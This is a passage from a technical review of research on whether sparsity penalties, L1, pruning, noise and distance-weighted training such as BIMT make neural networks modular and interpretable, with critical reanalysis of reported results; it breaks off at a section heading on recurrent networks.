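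Clune and colleagues' own results give a similar reason for caution. They also evolved networks to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task that doesn't split into halves. The connection cost still raised Q well above its level under selection for performance alone, though less than on the retina task. Some of the rise in Q therefore doesn't depend on the task being modular.

The separation of left and right inputs is harder to dismiss. There are 35 ways to divide eight inputs into two groups of four, and only one matches the task. A network that became sparse without regard to function would rarely split its inputs that way. The networks penalized for their number of connections did so in 52% of runs, without coordinates. This is probably because the penalty removed connections that the task didn't need, and the task needed few between the halves.

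Other simulations also suggest that sparsity and a separable task work together:

- Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, used neither a connection cost nor coordinates. Their mutations multiplied weights by random numbers, so weights near zero tended to stay there and the networks became sparse. When every output depended on every input, the sparse networks did not divide into separate blocks. When particular groups of outputs depended on particular groups of inputs, they did. Mutations that added random numbers generally produced neither sparsity nor modules.
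- Espinosa-Soto evolved model gene networks and made them sparser partway through. If selection required two different patterns of gene activity, the normalized modularity score rose from 2.17 to 2.89. If it required only one, the score did not rise. Dense networks also became more modular when they had to produce two patterns, so sparsity was helpful but not necessary.
- Mengistu and colleagues selected for low cost, high performance and low modularity all at once. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, so a cheap network that works doesn't have to be modular.

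In *Modularity and Sparsity*, a study of evolved robot controllers, modularity was likewise a by-product of its correlation with sparsity. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Dehghani, 2026) offers a possible counterexample. Dehghani evolved recurrent networks to predict a chaotic system, and their average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29 while Q stayed near zero. This is weak evidence because evolution could adjust only five overall settings, such as network size and the number of connections per neuron. The wiring itself was always random, so modules had little opportunity to form.

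Sparsity may also explain one claimed benefit of modules, faster adaptation to a new task. When Clune and colleagues changed the retina question from "both halves" to "either half", networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one. Mengistu and colleagues, who found a similar advantage, acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of it, since a sparse network has fewer connections to adjust.

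### How far the results carry over

These networks are tiny. A retina network has at most 106 connections, and each weight takes one of four values. The tasks are also unusually easy to divide into modules. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) compared the retina task with controlling a six-legged robot, where the best division is much less obvious. Rewarding networks for matching a division chosen in advance worked well for the retina but not for the robot. A method may therefore find modules in the retina task because that task is easy to divide.

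The geometry also differs from BIMT's. The cost formula doesn't keep hidden neurons apart, so several can occupy the same point, and only the fixed inputs and outputs stop the whole network from collapsing to a single point with zero cost. In BIMT, hidden neurons have to spread out along their row, so distance could matter more than it did in these evolved networks.

Finally, evolution can delete a connection in one step and keep the change if the network still works. Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of connections, because shrinking a weight from 2 to 1 leaves the count unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The same change lowers an L1 penalty, which does provide a slope. The training method may matter a good deal. According to Clune and colleagues, Jacobs and Jordan reported in 1992 that favouring short connections made networks more modular under one learning algorithm,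 but Bullinaria failed to reproduce the result with other algorithms in 2001.

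## Networks trained for sparsity with no coordinates

Researchers can also get sparse networks from gradient descent by penalizing weights, pruning them, or both. When the neurons have no positions, any modules must come from the task, the sparsity or some other feature of training. Results on whether L1 encourages modules seem to conflict. Image classifiers trained with L1 and then pruned divide into clusters less cleanly than classifiers that were only pruned. When a network learns several tasks at once, though, an L1 penalty makes many of its weights specialize in a single task.

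### Pruned image classifiers

Filan and colleagues first studied pruning alone in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which their 2021 paper replaced. They trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles, shrunk and converted to grayscale (CIFAR-10). After training each network and pruning 90% of its weights, they divided it into four groups with a clustering algorithm and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies. They also repeated the experiment with dropout, a common training method that turns off a random selection of neurons at each step. Each row of the table covers ten networks.

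| Images | Dropout | Test accuracy | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 98.4% | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 |
| Digits | Yes | 97.9% | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 |
| Clothing | No | 89.3% | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 86.9% | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 |
| Photographs | No | 41.5% | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Photographs | Yes | 42.2% | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 |

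The differences on digits and clothing are reliable but small. Dividing n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. Without dropout, this share is 50% for the digit networks and 51% for their shuffled copies. For the clothing networks it is 47%, compared with 50% for their copies. On photographs, five of the ten networks trained without dropout clustered worse than all of their shuffled copies.

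Experiments with random data help separate the effect of pruning from that of learning. When networks were trained on too many randomly labeled noise images to memorize, pruning lowered the n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09 (lower means more clusterable). The shuffled copies scored 2.08, so sparsity explains the whole improvement. With only 3,000 noise images, networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than every shuffled copy, averaging 1.88 against 2.01. So pruning alone raised only absolute clusterability. Relative clusterability, measured against the shuffled copies, appeared when the network also learned something. This agrees with the surveys of random networks in the evolutionary work.

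Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the surviving weights, which keeps the pattern of connections but changes their strengths. The resulting networks clustered better than fully shuffled ones but worse than the trained networks. Both the pattern of connections and their strengths therefore contribute to the clusters.

It is much less clear whether the clusters do anything distinct. In one clothing network trained with dropout, Filan and colleagues silenced each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from silencing 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. Silencing some parts of clusters did more damage than silencing any of the random sets and lowered accuracy by over a percentage point, but many other parts were too small or made little difference. Filan and colleagues say their paper offers "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the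 modules.

### What L1 adds to pruning

The 2021 paper added uniform L1 before magnitude pruning, the baseline that a distance-weighted method has to beat. Filan and colleagues used an L1 strength of 5 × 10⁻⁵, twelve groups, 50 shuffled copies and five runs per condition. The table compares the digit task with a regression task that is easier to divide. In the regression task, networks receive two numbers, x and y, and must output 512 polynomials, each the sum of a different selection from the same nine terms. A network could compute terms such as x² and xy² separately and then add them.

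| Task | L1 | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 | 98.0% correct |
| Digits | Yes | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 97.9% correct |
| Digits | No | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 98.4% correct |
| Digits | Yes | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 | 98.1% correct |
| Polynomials | No | No | 9.81 | 10.19 | 5 of 5 | Loss 0.046 |
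| Polynomials | Yes | No | 9.21 | 9.28 | 3 of 5 | Loss 0.319 |
| Polynomials | No | Yes | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 | Loss 0.024 |
| Polynomials | Yes | Yes | 6.67 | 8.47 | 5 of 5 | Loss 0.192 |

On digits, L1 raised absolute clusterability before pruning, lowering the n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06. After pruning, the L1 networks were less clusterable than networks trained without a penalty, and barely more clusterable than untrained ones. They were never more clusterable than their shuffled copies, before or after pruning. The pattern was the same on clothing. The L1 networks were about as accurate as those trained without a penalty.

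The strangest figure is the n-cut of 2.72 for shuffled copies of the pruned L1 networks. A likely explanation, which Filan and colleagues do not test, is that L1 leaves most of a layer's weight in a few strong connections. Shuffling places these at random, so they rarely meet. The graph then breaks into small fragments with little weight between them, which count as excellent modules under n-cut. A working network can't break up this way, because its strong connections have to form paths from the pixels to the answer. The shuffling test is therefore harder for L1 networks to pass than for others.

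The networks trained with L1 and pruning still score poorly in absolute terms. In these networks, 84% of the average group's connection strength leads out of the group, compared with 74% after pruning alone. For digit recognition, at least, this study does not support the idea that L1 and pruning are enough to produce structural modules.

The polynomial task gives the opposite result. L1 and pruning together produced the lowest n-cut and the largest margin below the shuffled copies (1.80, against 1.29 for pruning alone). Uniform sparsity can therefore produce structural modules beyond what the number of remaining weights explains. But the test loss was eight times that of networks that were only pruned, so this isn't a matched comparison. A network that fails to fit some of the terms may be easier to divide.

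Another experiment, which did not use L1, also suggests that the task matters. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in each image. In one version, the digits matched and the network had to name them. In the other, the network had to add two unrelated digits and give the last digit of the sum, which rewards processing each half of the image separately. After pruning, the average margin below the shuffled copies was 0.11 for matching digits and 0.72 for sums. The difference was much smaller with clothing images, 0.35 against 0.41.

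The results were less encouraging for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. None trained with an L1 penalty beat all its shuffled copies, with or without pruning.

Changing the starting weights can produce much stronger clusters without positions. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random labels, then multiplied the starting weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6 and those between neurons with different labels by 0.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. After ordinary training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled copies, and were 98.3% accurate. The labels are arbitrary, so these clusters do not necessarily reflect the task. But if the goal is only structural modules in a perceptron, this method produces them without a distance penalty and with almost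 no loss of accuracy.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

The best evidence that L1 produces functional modules comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained 30 networks per condition, each on five related tasks. The input is two whole numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits. The network must compute the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate outputs for each task. It has three hidden layers of 300 neurons and learns all five tasks together from 2,500 pairs, with another 2,500 held out.

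The penalty is the sum of the average absolute weights in each layer's weight matrix. It uses no positions, and its rate is uniform within a layer but differs between layers. The input matrix has 4,200 weights, while each matrix between hidden layers has 90,000, so the penalty on a unit of weight is about 21 times as large in the input matrix.

To find the part of a network that computes one rule, they ranked the weights by how much setting each one to zero changed that rule's outputs. They kept the top quarter in each matrix, except any with practically no effect. They then set all other weights to zero at once and tested the remaining subnetwork on every rule. The subnetwork counts as a module if it still computes its own rule and does worse on the others.

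Without a penalty, the subnetworks contained about a quarter of all weights and computed their own rules incompletely. With a penalty of strength 1, they were about as large but much more accurate. At strength 5, they were far smaller and nearly as accurate as the full network. The smallest subnetwork for a(a + b) in these experiments had 1.1% of the weights, or about 2,200.

Shi and colleagues also defined a selectivity score, M. For each weight, let p be the share of its effect that falls on each rule, counting only rules for which the weight was in the top quarter. With five rules, the weight's score is

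z = (Σ p² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

For each weight, z is 1 if the weight affects only one rule, 0.375 if it affects two rules equally and 0 if it affects all five equally. M is the average of z over the weights in a layer, with more important weights counting for more.

The table gives the median M in the deepest block of weights, between the second and third hidden layers. These values use a gradient-based estimate of each weight's effect, which is faster than silencing the weights directly and gave the same pattern. The last column gives the number of rules that would equally share a weight with that score.

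| Strength | Coefficient used in training | Median M | Equivalent number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.277 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.883 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.874 | 1.1 |

At strength 5, the typical important weight in this block served almost only one rule. This specialization took time, with M rising from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.883 after 5,000. The middle block specialized less, and the block leading from the inputs stayed comparatively unspecialized.

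The layers differ because the rules can share early processing, since four of the five need *a* and four need *b*, but each rule has its own outputs. If L1 leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight that feeds that neuron serves only that rule. Shi and colleagues offer a related mathematical argument that L1 can identify the right set of inputs for a simple linear model if the useful inputs are distinct enough from the useless ones, and that deeper layers may make them more distinct. They present this as an interpretation because the proof applies to a linear approximation of the network.

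M might also rise simply because a weight in a sparse network has fewer routes to the outputs, so it tends to affect fewer rules even if the connections are random. Filan and colleagues' shuffled copies control for this kind of effect in n-cut, but M has no such control here. The subnetwork tests are stronger evidence, because random connections would not compute a rule correctly.

Shi and colleagues also joined subnetworks without retraining them. They fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with a, into the multiplication subnetwork, which should give a(a + b). At strengths 5 and 10, the combined network matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule. A second arrangement, which computed a² and ab separately, then added them, did almost as well. These results are good evidence that the subnetworks are reusable.

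### Accuracy, other penalties and other tasks

The largest gap in this study is that it doesn't show how much accuracy the networks lose when trained for sparsity. Shi and colleagues report each subnetwork's accuracy as a share of the full network's, so a loss that affects both may not show up. Their supplement does not list the full networks' accuracy at each strength. It gives only the lowest accuracy on a(a + b) among the 120 networks trained at the four strengths, which was 78.2% of output digits. Guessing would get at least half right. It is therefore unclear whether strength 5 achieves its selectivity without a large loss of accuracy.

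In a smaller benchmark with an L1 coefficient of 1 and much shorter training, networks that learned all five rules got 76.4% of digits right, against 86.8% for networks that each learned one rule. Both groups were trained with the L1 penalty, so the gap does not measure the effect of L1 on accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also compared L0.5, L1 and L2 penalties at strength 5. L0.5 penalizes the square root of each absolute weight. The L0.5 and L1 networks had small subnetworks that computed their rules well, with strong specialization in the deeper layers. The L2 networks had larger, less accurate subnetworks and lower M in the deeper layers. We would expect this if exact zeros matter, but at the same strength the three penalties also push a small weight toward zero by very different amounts. For a weight of 0.01, the gradient of the penalty before multiplying by the strength is 5 under L0.5,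 1 under L1 and 0.02 under L2. Testing each penalty at a range of strengths would show how much of the difference comes from the penalty's form.

The same procedure found selective subnetworks in two other groups of tasks, logical operations on binary patterns and arithmetic on pictures of digits. It also found them in a small transformer with two attention blocks, in 23 runs on the original arithmetic rules. The transformer runs used only one penalty strength and had no unpenalized control, so they show that selective subnetworks exist in another architecture but not that L1 caused them.

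### Modules from noise

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete produced modules without giving neurons positions or encouraging sparsity. Their main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different nonlinear function of one input. The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and starts fully connected, so it can mix the inputs and then separate them again.

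The networks were trained with random noise added to each neuron's activity. Noise of constant size produced no modules. When the noise grew with the neuron's activity, the connections in each layer separated into four groups, one per function. Stronger noise gave clearer groups but larger errors on the task.

They then derived a penalty that has the same effect without randomness:

penalty = Σ w² h²

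Here h is a neuron's activity and w is a weight leading out of it. The product of h and w measures how much the neuron's noise disrupts the next layer. If the noise is constant, h drops out and the penalty becomes L2, which is the same whether signals are mixed or separate. When the penalty includes h, it is larger if unrelated signals are mixed. When the task required mixing two of the signals, the trained networks mixed them only in the layer where this was needed.

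This may also explain why Filan and colleagues got their clearest clusters with dropout. Dropout changes an active neuron's output more than a less active one's, so it acts as noise that grows with activity. Qian and colleagues confirmed that dropout led to modular connections on their own task.

Their finding that L1 gives sparse connections without modules on the simpler copying task is less convincing, because a network that copied exactly with the lowest possible L1 penalty would have perfectly isolated modules. With four inputs, that minimum is 8, reached by four separate chains that each have one hidden neuron and two weights of 1. Dividing all 32 hidden neurons evenly among the inputs would raise the penalty to about 22.6.

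The measurement may be part of the problem. Qian and colleagues rescale every hidden neuron's incoming weights to the same overall size before looking for groups. Most neurons in an L1 network are nearly dead, so rescaling makes their tiny leftover weights count as much as those of the few working neurons. Qian and colleagues report that L1 made the scores unstable in the deeper networks. Pruning the L1 networks before measuring them would be a fairer test.

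The task is also ideal for modules because its four parts never interact. Even so, the training data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of parts.

### Sparse language models

Sparsity without positions also works at a larger scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping progressively fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This amounts to magnitude pruning throughout training, without an L1 penalty, although they also limited how many neurons could be active at once.

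They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task. Because the models had equal loss, the comparison shows that sparse weights localize a computation much better than dense ones do.

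Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. When they made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits got smaller but its predictions got worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. They had not managed to scale the method past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

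*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

### Why specialized weights need not form clusters

The results from image classifiers and arithmetic networks are compatible because n-cut measures how well a network divides into groups, while M measures how specialized its individual weights are.

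A network with six weights shows how much these measures can differ. Inputs a and b both feed two hidden neurons, g and h. Neuron g feeds only output p, h feeds only output q, and every weight is 1. Silencing any weight changes only one output, so M would be 1, its maximum. But the two tasks share both inputs, so the network does not divide cleanly. The best split groups each hidden neuron with its output and one input, and two of the six connections still run between the groups. Module isolation is only 0.5, Q is 0.17 and n-cut is 0.67.

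The arithmetic networks resemble this example, since most of the rules need both numbers. The circuits in sparse language models also resemble it. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. So although the circuit is small enough to understand completely, it is not separate from the rest of the network.

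The tasks also differ. Digit recognition is a single task with no obvious way to divide it among independent groups of neurons. Neither Filan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues measured both n-cut and task selectivity on the same networks, so it is unknown how well the arithmetic networks would cluster.

Shi and colleagues did not train any networks with a distance-weighted penalty, but their results limit how much one could add to L1. In the deepest layer, L1 already brings M to 0.88 out of 1, leaving little room for improvement. There is more room in the earlier layers, and in structural scores on tasks whose parts share inputs. If a distance-weighted penalty led a network to make separate copies of shared neurons, as the worked example suggests it could, the difference should appear in those scores.

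## The original five-way ablation and its repeat on handwritten digits

In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues trained the same network to fit two formulas under every setting of the ablation grid, from no penalty to full BIMT. Nainani repeated the ablation with networks that recognize handwritten digits. Both found that BIMT did better than L1, but neither reports adjusting the L1 penalty to match BIMT's.

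### Two products, five networks

The network in the original ablation has four inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. It has to learn

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃

y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

An efficient solution computes the products x₁x₄ and x₂x₃ separately, then adds them for one output and subtracts them for the other. The products share no inputs, so the hidden layers can split into two parallel parts. The parts must join at the end because each output depends on both products.

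The inputs start with x₁ and x₄ at opposite ends of the row and the other pair between them. BIMT can swap inputs as well as hidden neurons, so it can bring x₁ next to x₄. Without swapping, at least some of the connections for their product have to be long.

Liu and colleagues judged the five networks by eye. The BIMT network was the simplest and had two clearly separate parts. Combining L1 with either distance or swapping gave networks they called "reasonably interpretable". The network with L1 alone was fairly sparse, but they did not consider it modular.

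Swapping neurons under L1's uniform penalty should change only the layout. If the L1 + swapping network looks reasonably interpretable and the L1 network doesn't, much of the L1 network's apparent disorder probably comes from its layout. Liu and colleagues give no modularity score for the five networks, so it is unclear how much disorder would remain after rearranging the L1 network's neurons.

Liu described the origin of swapping in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Seeing is Believing with MIT’s Ziming Liu*. Without swapping, a drawing of an early modular addition network looked like a double helix, with strands that crossed and then crossed back. Max Tegmark suggested swapping neurons as the simplest way to untangle it. Liu said that swapping only makes the picture look better on some tasks, but on others it also lowers the prediction loss, because shorter wiring reduces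 the distance-weighted penalty on useful weights.

The BIMT network had a higher test loss than the unpenalized network but a lower one than the L1 network. Liu and colleagues called the increase over the unpenalized network "small" in the preprint and "moderate" in the journal version.

BIMT's lower loss than L1 would favour geometry if the penalties were comparable, but Liu and colleagues do not give the L1 network's λ. They suggest setting A to 0 to remove the distance term. If y* was 0.1, as in their other formula experiments, every weight would then be penalized at a rate of only 0.1λ, and we would expect the L1 network to fit the formulas better than BIMT. If they used the textbook penalty, λ Σ |w|, the rate would be ten times BIMT's rate for a vertical connection, and a higher loss would be unsurprising. KindXiaoming's public code lists notebooks for six other experiments but none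 for this ablation.

Liu and colleagues show one network per method and do not say how many random starts they tried. In the interview, Liu suggested training 100 networks from different random starts and studying the most interpretable one. That is sensible for understanding a task, but a network chosen this way is poor evidence of what a method usually produces. Liu does not say whether the team chose the ablation networks this way.

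### Pruning the five networks

Liu and colleagues also compared the five networks by pruning them. They set every weight and bias whose absolute value was below a threshold to zero, measured the test loss, and repeated this over a range of thresholds. BIMT and L1 + distance gave the best trade-off between test loss and the number of remaining parameters, better than L1 alone.

This is the ablation's best evidence that distance weighting changes the connections themselves, because moving neurons would not affect the curves. The ranking also fits the theory, since L1 + distance did about as well as full BIMT and L1 + swapping was not among the best methods. Swapping therefore contributed little to pruning.

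However, an L1 penalty that is too weak could produce the same ranking. If 30 weights are enough for the task but the L1 network spreads the computation over 100 moderately sized ones, pruning it to 30 would ruin it, even if a larger λ would have produced a good 30-weight network. Liu and colleagues also measured the loss after pruning without any further training.

### Accuracy and modularity on eight tasks

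The preprint also reports performance on eight other tasks, but compares only BIMT with no penalty. With BIMT, accuracy on the MNIST digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while accuracy on three other classification tasks stayed at 100%. Performance worsened most in relative terms on the formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), where the loss rose from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³.

A journal referee asked whether these figures came from single trials and questioned whether some of the networks had any modules. In response, Liu and colleagues ran five random starts per method, added L1 as a baseline and calculated Newman's Q. The table gives the averages from the published article. Percentages are accuracies, and the other performance figures are losses.

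| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Q, no penalty | Q, L1 | Q, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Sums of shared squares | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Square root formula | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two moons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
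| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Permutations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Regression from one example | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

In the two moons task, the network classifies points by which of two interlocking crescents they belong to. In the permutations task, it combines two reorderings of four objects into one. For regression from one example, a small transformer is given one pair of numbers, x and y, and predicts y for a new x on the same line through the origin.

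On the three formula tasks, L1 alone raised Q 74% to 82% as much as BIMT did. Similarly, in the evolved retina networks, a penalty on the number of connections raised Q three quarters as much as a penalty on their length. The figure for L1 was 71% for modular addition, 48% for permutations and 16% for digits. On the other two tasks, L1 did not raise Q at all.

BIMT had the highest Q on every task, and its lead over L1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Each gap is at least two and a half times its standard error, calculated from the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report. It is less clear whether geometry or sparsity caused the gaps, because the article does not report how many weights each network kept.

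A modest difference in sparsity could account for the gaps in Q on the formula tasks. If Q followed the 1/√d rule of Agdur and colleagues' lower bound, the BIMT networks would need 22% to 30% fewer weights than the L1 networks to produce those gaps. The gap on permutations would require about two thirds fewer. These figures are a rough guide, since the theorem gives only a minimum for Q.

The losses suggest that the L1 penalty was weaker on some tasks. On the shared squares, L1 barely changed the loss, while BIMT multiplied it by about seven. On the square root formula, BIMT added about 20 times as much loss as L1. In the earlier one-weight example, a penalty's extra loss grows with the square of its rate, so a 20-fold difference corresponds to a rate about 4.5 times as high. The nearly eightfold cut from setting A to 0 could easily produce a gap this large. The article gives no separate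 λ for L1.

Of the three formula tasks, the one with two independent formulas gives the fairest comparison, because L1 and BIMT had similar losses on it. Q was 0.512 for L1 and 0.581 for BIMT (p ≈ 0.03). But Q cannot exceed 0.50 for two groups, so in at least some runs the grouping must have cut the task's two independent halves into smaller pieces. The difference in Q may reflect how neatly those pieces divide rather than how well each method separated the two formulas.

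BIMT also had a higher Q than L1 on tasks where there is little reason to expect modules. In the interview, Liu said that two moons and regression from one example have no obvious subtasks, so the whole network may be one module. Yet BIMT's lead was 0.05 and 0.08 on these tasks, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 on the three formula tasks. A lead of that size is therefore weak evidence that BIMT found the parts of a task. Liu was also "a little bit worried that locality is not exactly modularity".

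The permutation task provides the strongest evidence for geometry in the table. BIMT's lead in Q was 0.263, by far the largest, and both methods reached 100% accuracy. But two methods with perfect accuracy can still differ greatly in loss and sparsity, so this task would be a good first choice for a matched comparison.

Liu and colleagues tested one BIMT network for modular addition that had three groups of neurons running in parallel. Knocking out any one group reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the groups are important but not independent. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters correcting one another's errors, although a majority vote among three reliable, independent voters would usually still be right without one of them. When the interviewer raised this, Liu called voting "more like a metaphor" and said the groups cooperate. The researchers did not run the same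 test on an L1 network.

Uniform L1 may also partly explain why this network is easy to interpret. In two of the groups, the learned representations of the 59 numbers form circles when plotted against pairs of individual neurons. Earlier researchers had to process the representations of ordinary networks before such circles became visible. Liu and colleagues think the circles line up with individual neurons here probably because the L1 penalty also applies to the number representations.

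They did not measure how much the penalty reduced accuracy across a range of strengths. For digits, they raised λ in four stages, from 0.001 to 0.3, but the table gives only the final accuracy. Liu said in the interview that changing λ should trade accuracy against sparsity, and that they had not tried smaller values for the formulas.

### Finding circuits for circles and lines

Nainani asked whether BIMT makes it easier to find the circuits behind particular behaviours. The study used one MNIST network for each of the five settings, with the default hyperparameters from Liu and colleagues' code. Digits are a difficult case for modules, and in the interview Liu was not confident that the original MNIST network had modules.

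The method, *activation patching*, uses pairs of images that differ in one important way. To look for neurons that detect circles, Nainani paired images such as an 8 and a 3. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the 8 and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Run it on the 3, but replace one neuron's activity with the value recorded for the 8.
3. Measure how close the output comes to the original output for the 8.
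4. Repeat this for the other neurons, then keep the ones in each layer that bring the output closest.

The neurons that remain form the circuit. For straight lines, Nainani used pairs such as a 4 and a 9. A circuit found this way distinguishes the chosen digits, but it may use features other than circles or lines.

The table compares these circuits with the networks they came from. The logit difference measures how far the circuit's logits (its raw scores for the ten digits) are from the full network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the fraction of connections missing from the circuit. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

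| Training | Circles: logit difference | Circles: sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 |
| L1 + distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 |
| L1 + swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 |

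BIMT has the best result in every column, but L1 accounts for most of the improvement over no penalty. L1 achieved 86% of BIMT's reduction in logit difference for circles and 99% for lines. The circuits also performed similarly when Nainani tested them on 3s and 8s, with the BIMT circuit getting 97.0% right and the L1 circuit 96.1%.

The sparsity figures probably reflect how many weights each network had left after training more than they reflect its modules. The unpenalized network's circuits are equally sparse for circles and lines, as we would expect if the method keeps a fixed number of neurons per layer. Those neurons can have at most about 13.6% of the network's connections. On that assumption, training with L1 left about a third of the possible connections in the circle circuit, L1 + distance left 13%, and BIMT left 10%.

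The BIMT circuit had less than a third as many connections as the L1 circuit. If the full networks differed by the same factor, the rough 1/√d rule would predict a Q 1.8 times as high for BIMT as for L1. That difference would account for a little over half of the gap between L1 and BIMT in Liu and colleagues' digit experiment. The rest could come from geometry or from the rule's imprecision.

Unequal sparsity also makes the logit differences hard to interpret. If few neurons in a network contribute to its output, a circuit of fixed size will include a larger share of them and reproduce the output better. Penalties can also shrink a network's logits, and the measure does not adjust for logit size. A fair test would match the networks' sparsity and accuracy before looking for circuits.

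### One network per method

Nainani calculated the confidence intervals from 50 samples of 500 images, using the same trained networks each time. The intervals therefore measure how much the scores vary with the choice of images, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

The difference between L1 and L1 + swapping gives a rough idea of that variation, because swapping should not matter under uniform L1. The network with swapping had a logit difference 0.39 lower for circles but 0.31 higher for lines, an inconsistency we would expect from chance.

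BIMT's advantage over L1 for lines was 0.05, much smaller than either of these differences. For circles it was 1.07, about three times their typical size. The circle result is suggestive, but two differences give a very poor estimate of the variation between runs. A t-test based on them gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is optimistic because both differences come from the same pair of networks.

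Distance weighting alone has a less consistent effect. Compared with L1, L1 + distance lowered the logit difference by 0.55 for circles and raised it by 0.08 for lines. Adding swapping to L1 + distance lowered it by 0.52 for circles and 0.14 for lines. Swapping could have an effect here because it changes the penalty on each weight, but one network per method is too few to show that it does.

Nainani also found that circuit discovery was fastest with BIMT and attributed this to a smaller search space, but the advantage was tiny. For circles, discovery took 93.8 seconds with BIMT, 94.3 with L1 and 95.4 with no penalty. For lines, it took 84.5, 86.1 and 86.5 seconds. If sparsity greatly reduced the search, discovery should have been much slower in the unpenalized network. The method appears to test nearly the same number of neurons in every network.

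A smaller circuit isn't necessarily easier to understand, either. Nainani warns that strong penalties might force individual neurons to respond to mixtures of unrelated features, but the study did not test this.

Networks trained with swaps needed about 1.5 times as much memory and much more training time, while calculating distances added little to either. Nainani reports that the BIMT network took 65.8 seconds to process 500,000 images and the L1 network took 64.7 seconds. The networks have the same number of neurons and do the same calculations after training, so this difference probably comes from measurement noise or a detail of the code.

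## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to recurrent networks that learn 20 tasks at once. They were looking for "anatomical modules", groups of neurons that do similar work, sit close together and connect strongly to one another. BIMT networks developed visible patches of similar neurons, and L1 networks did not. The patches are good evidence about where similar neurons sit, but much weaker evidence about how those neurons connect.

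### Twenty tasks on a grid

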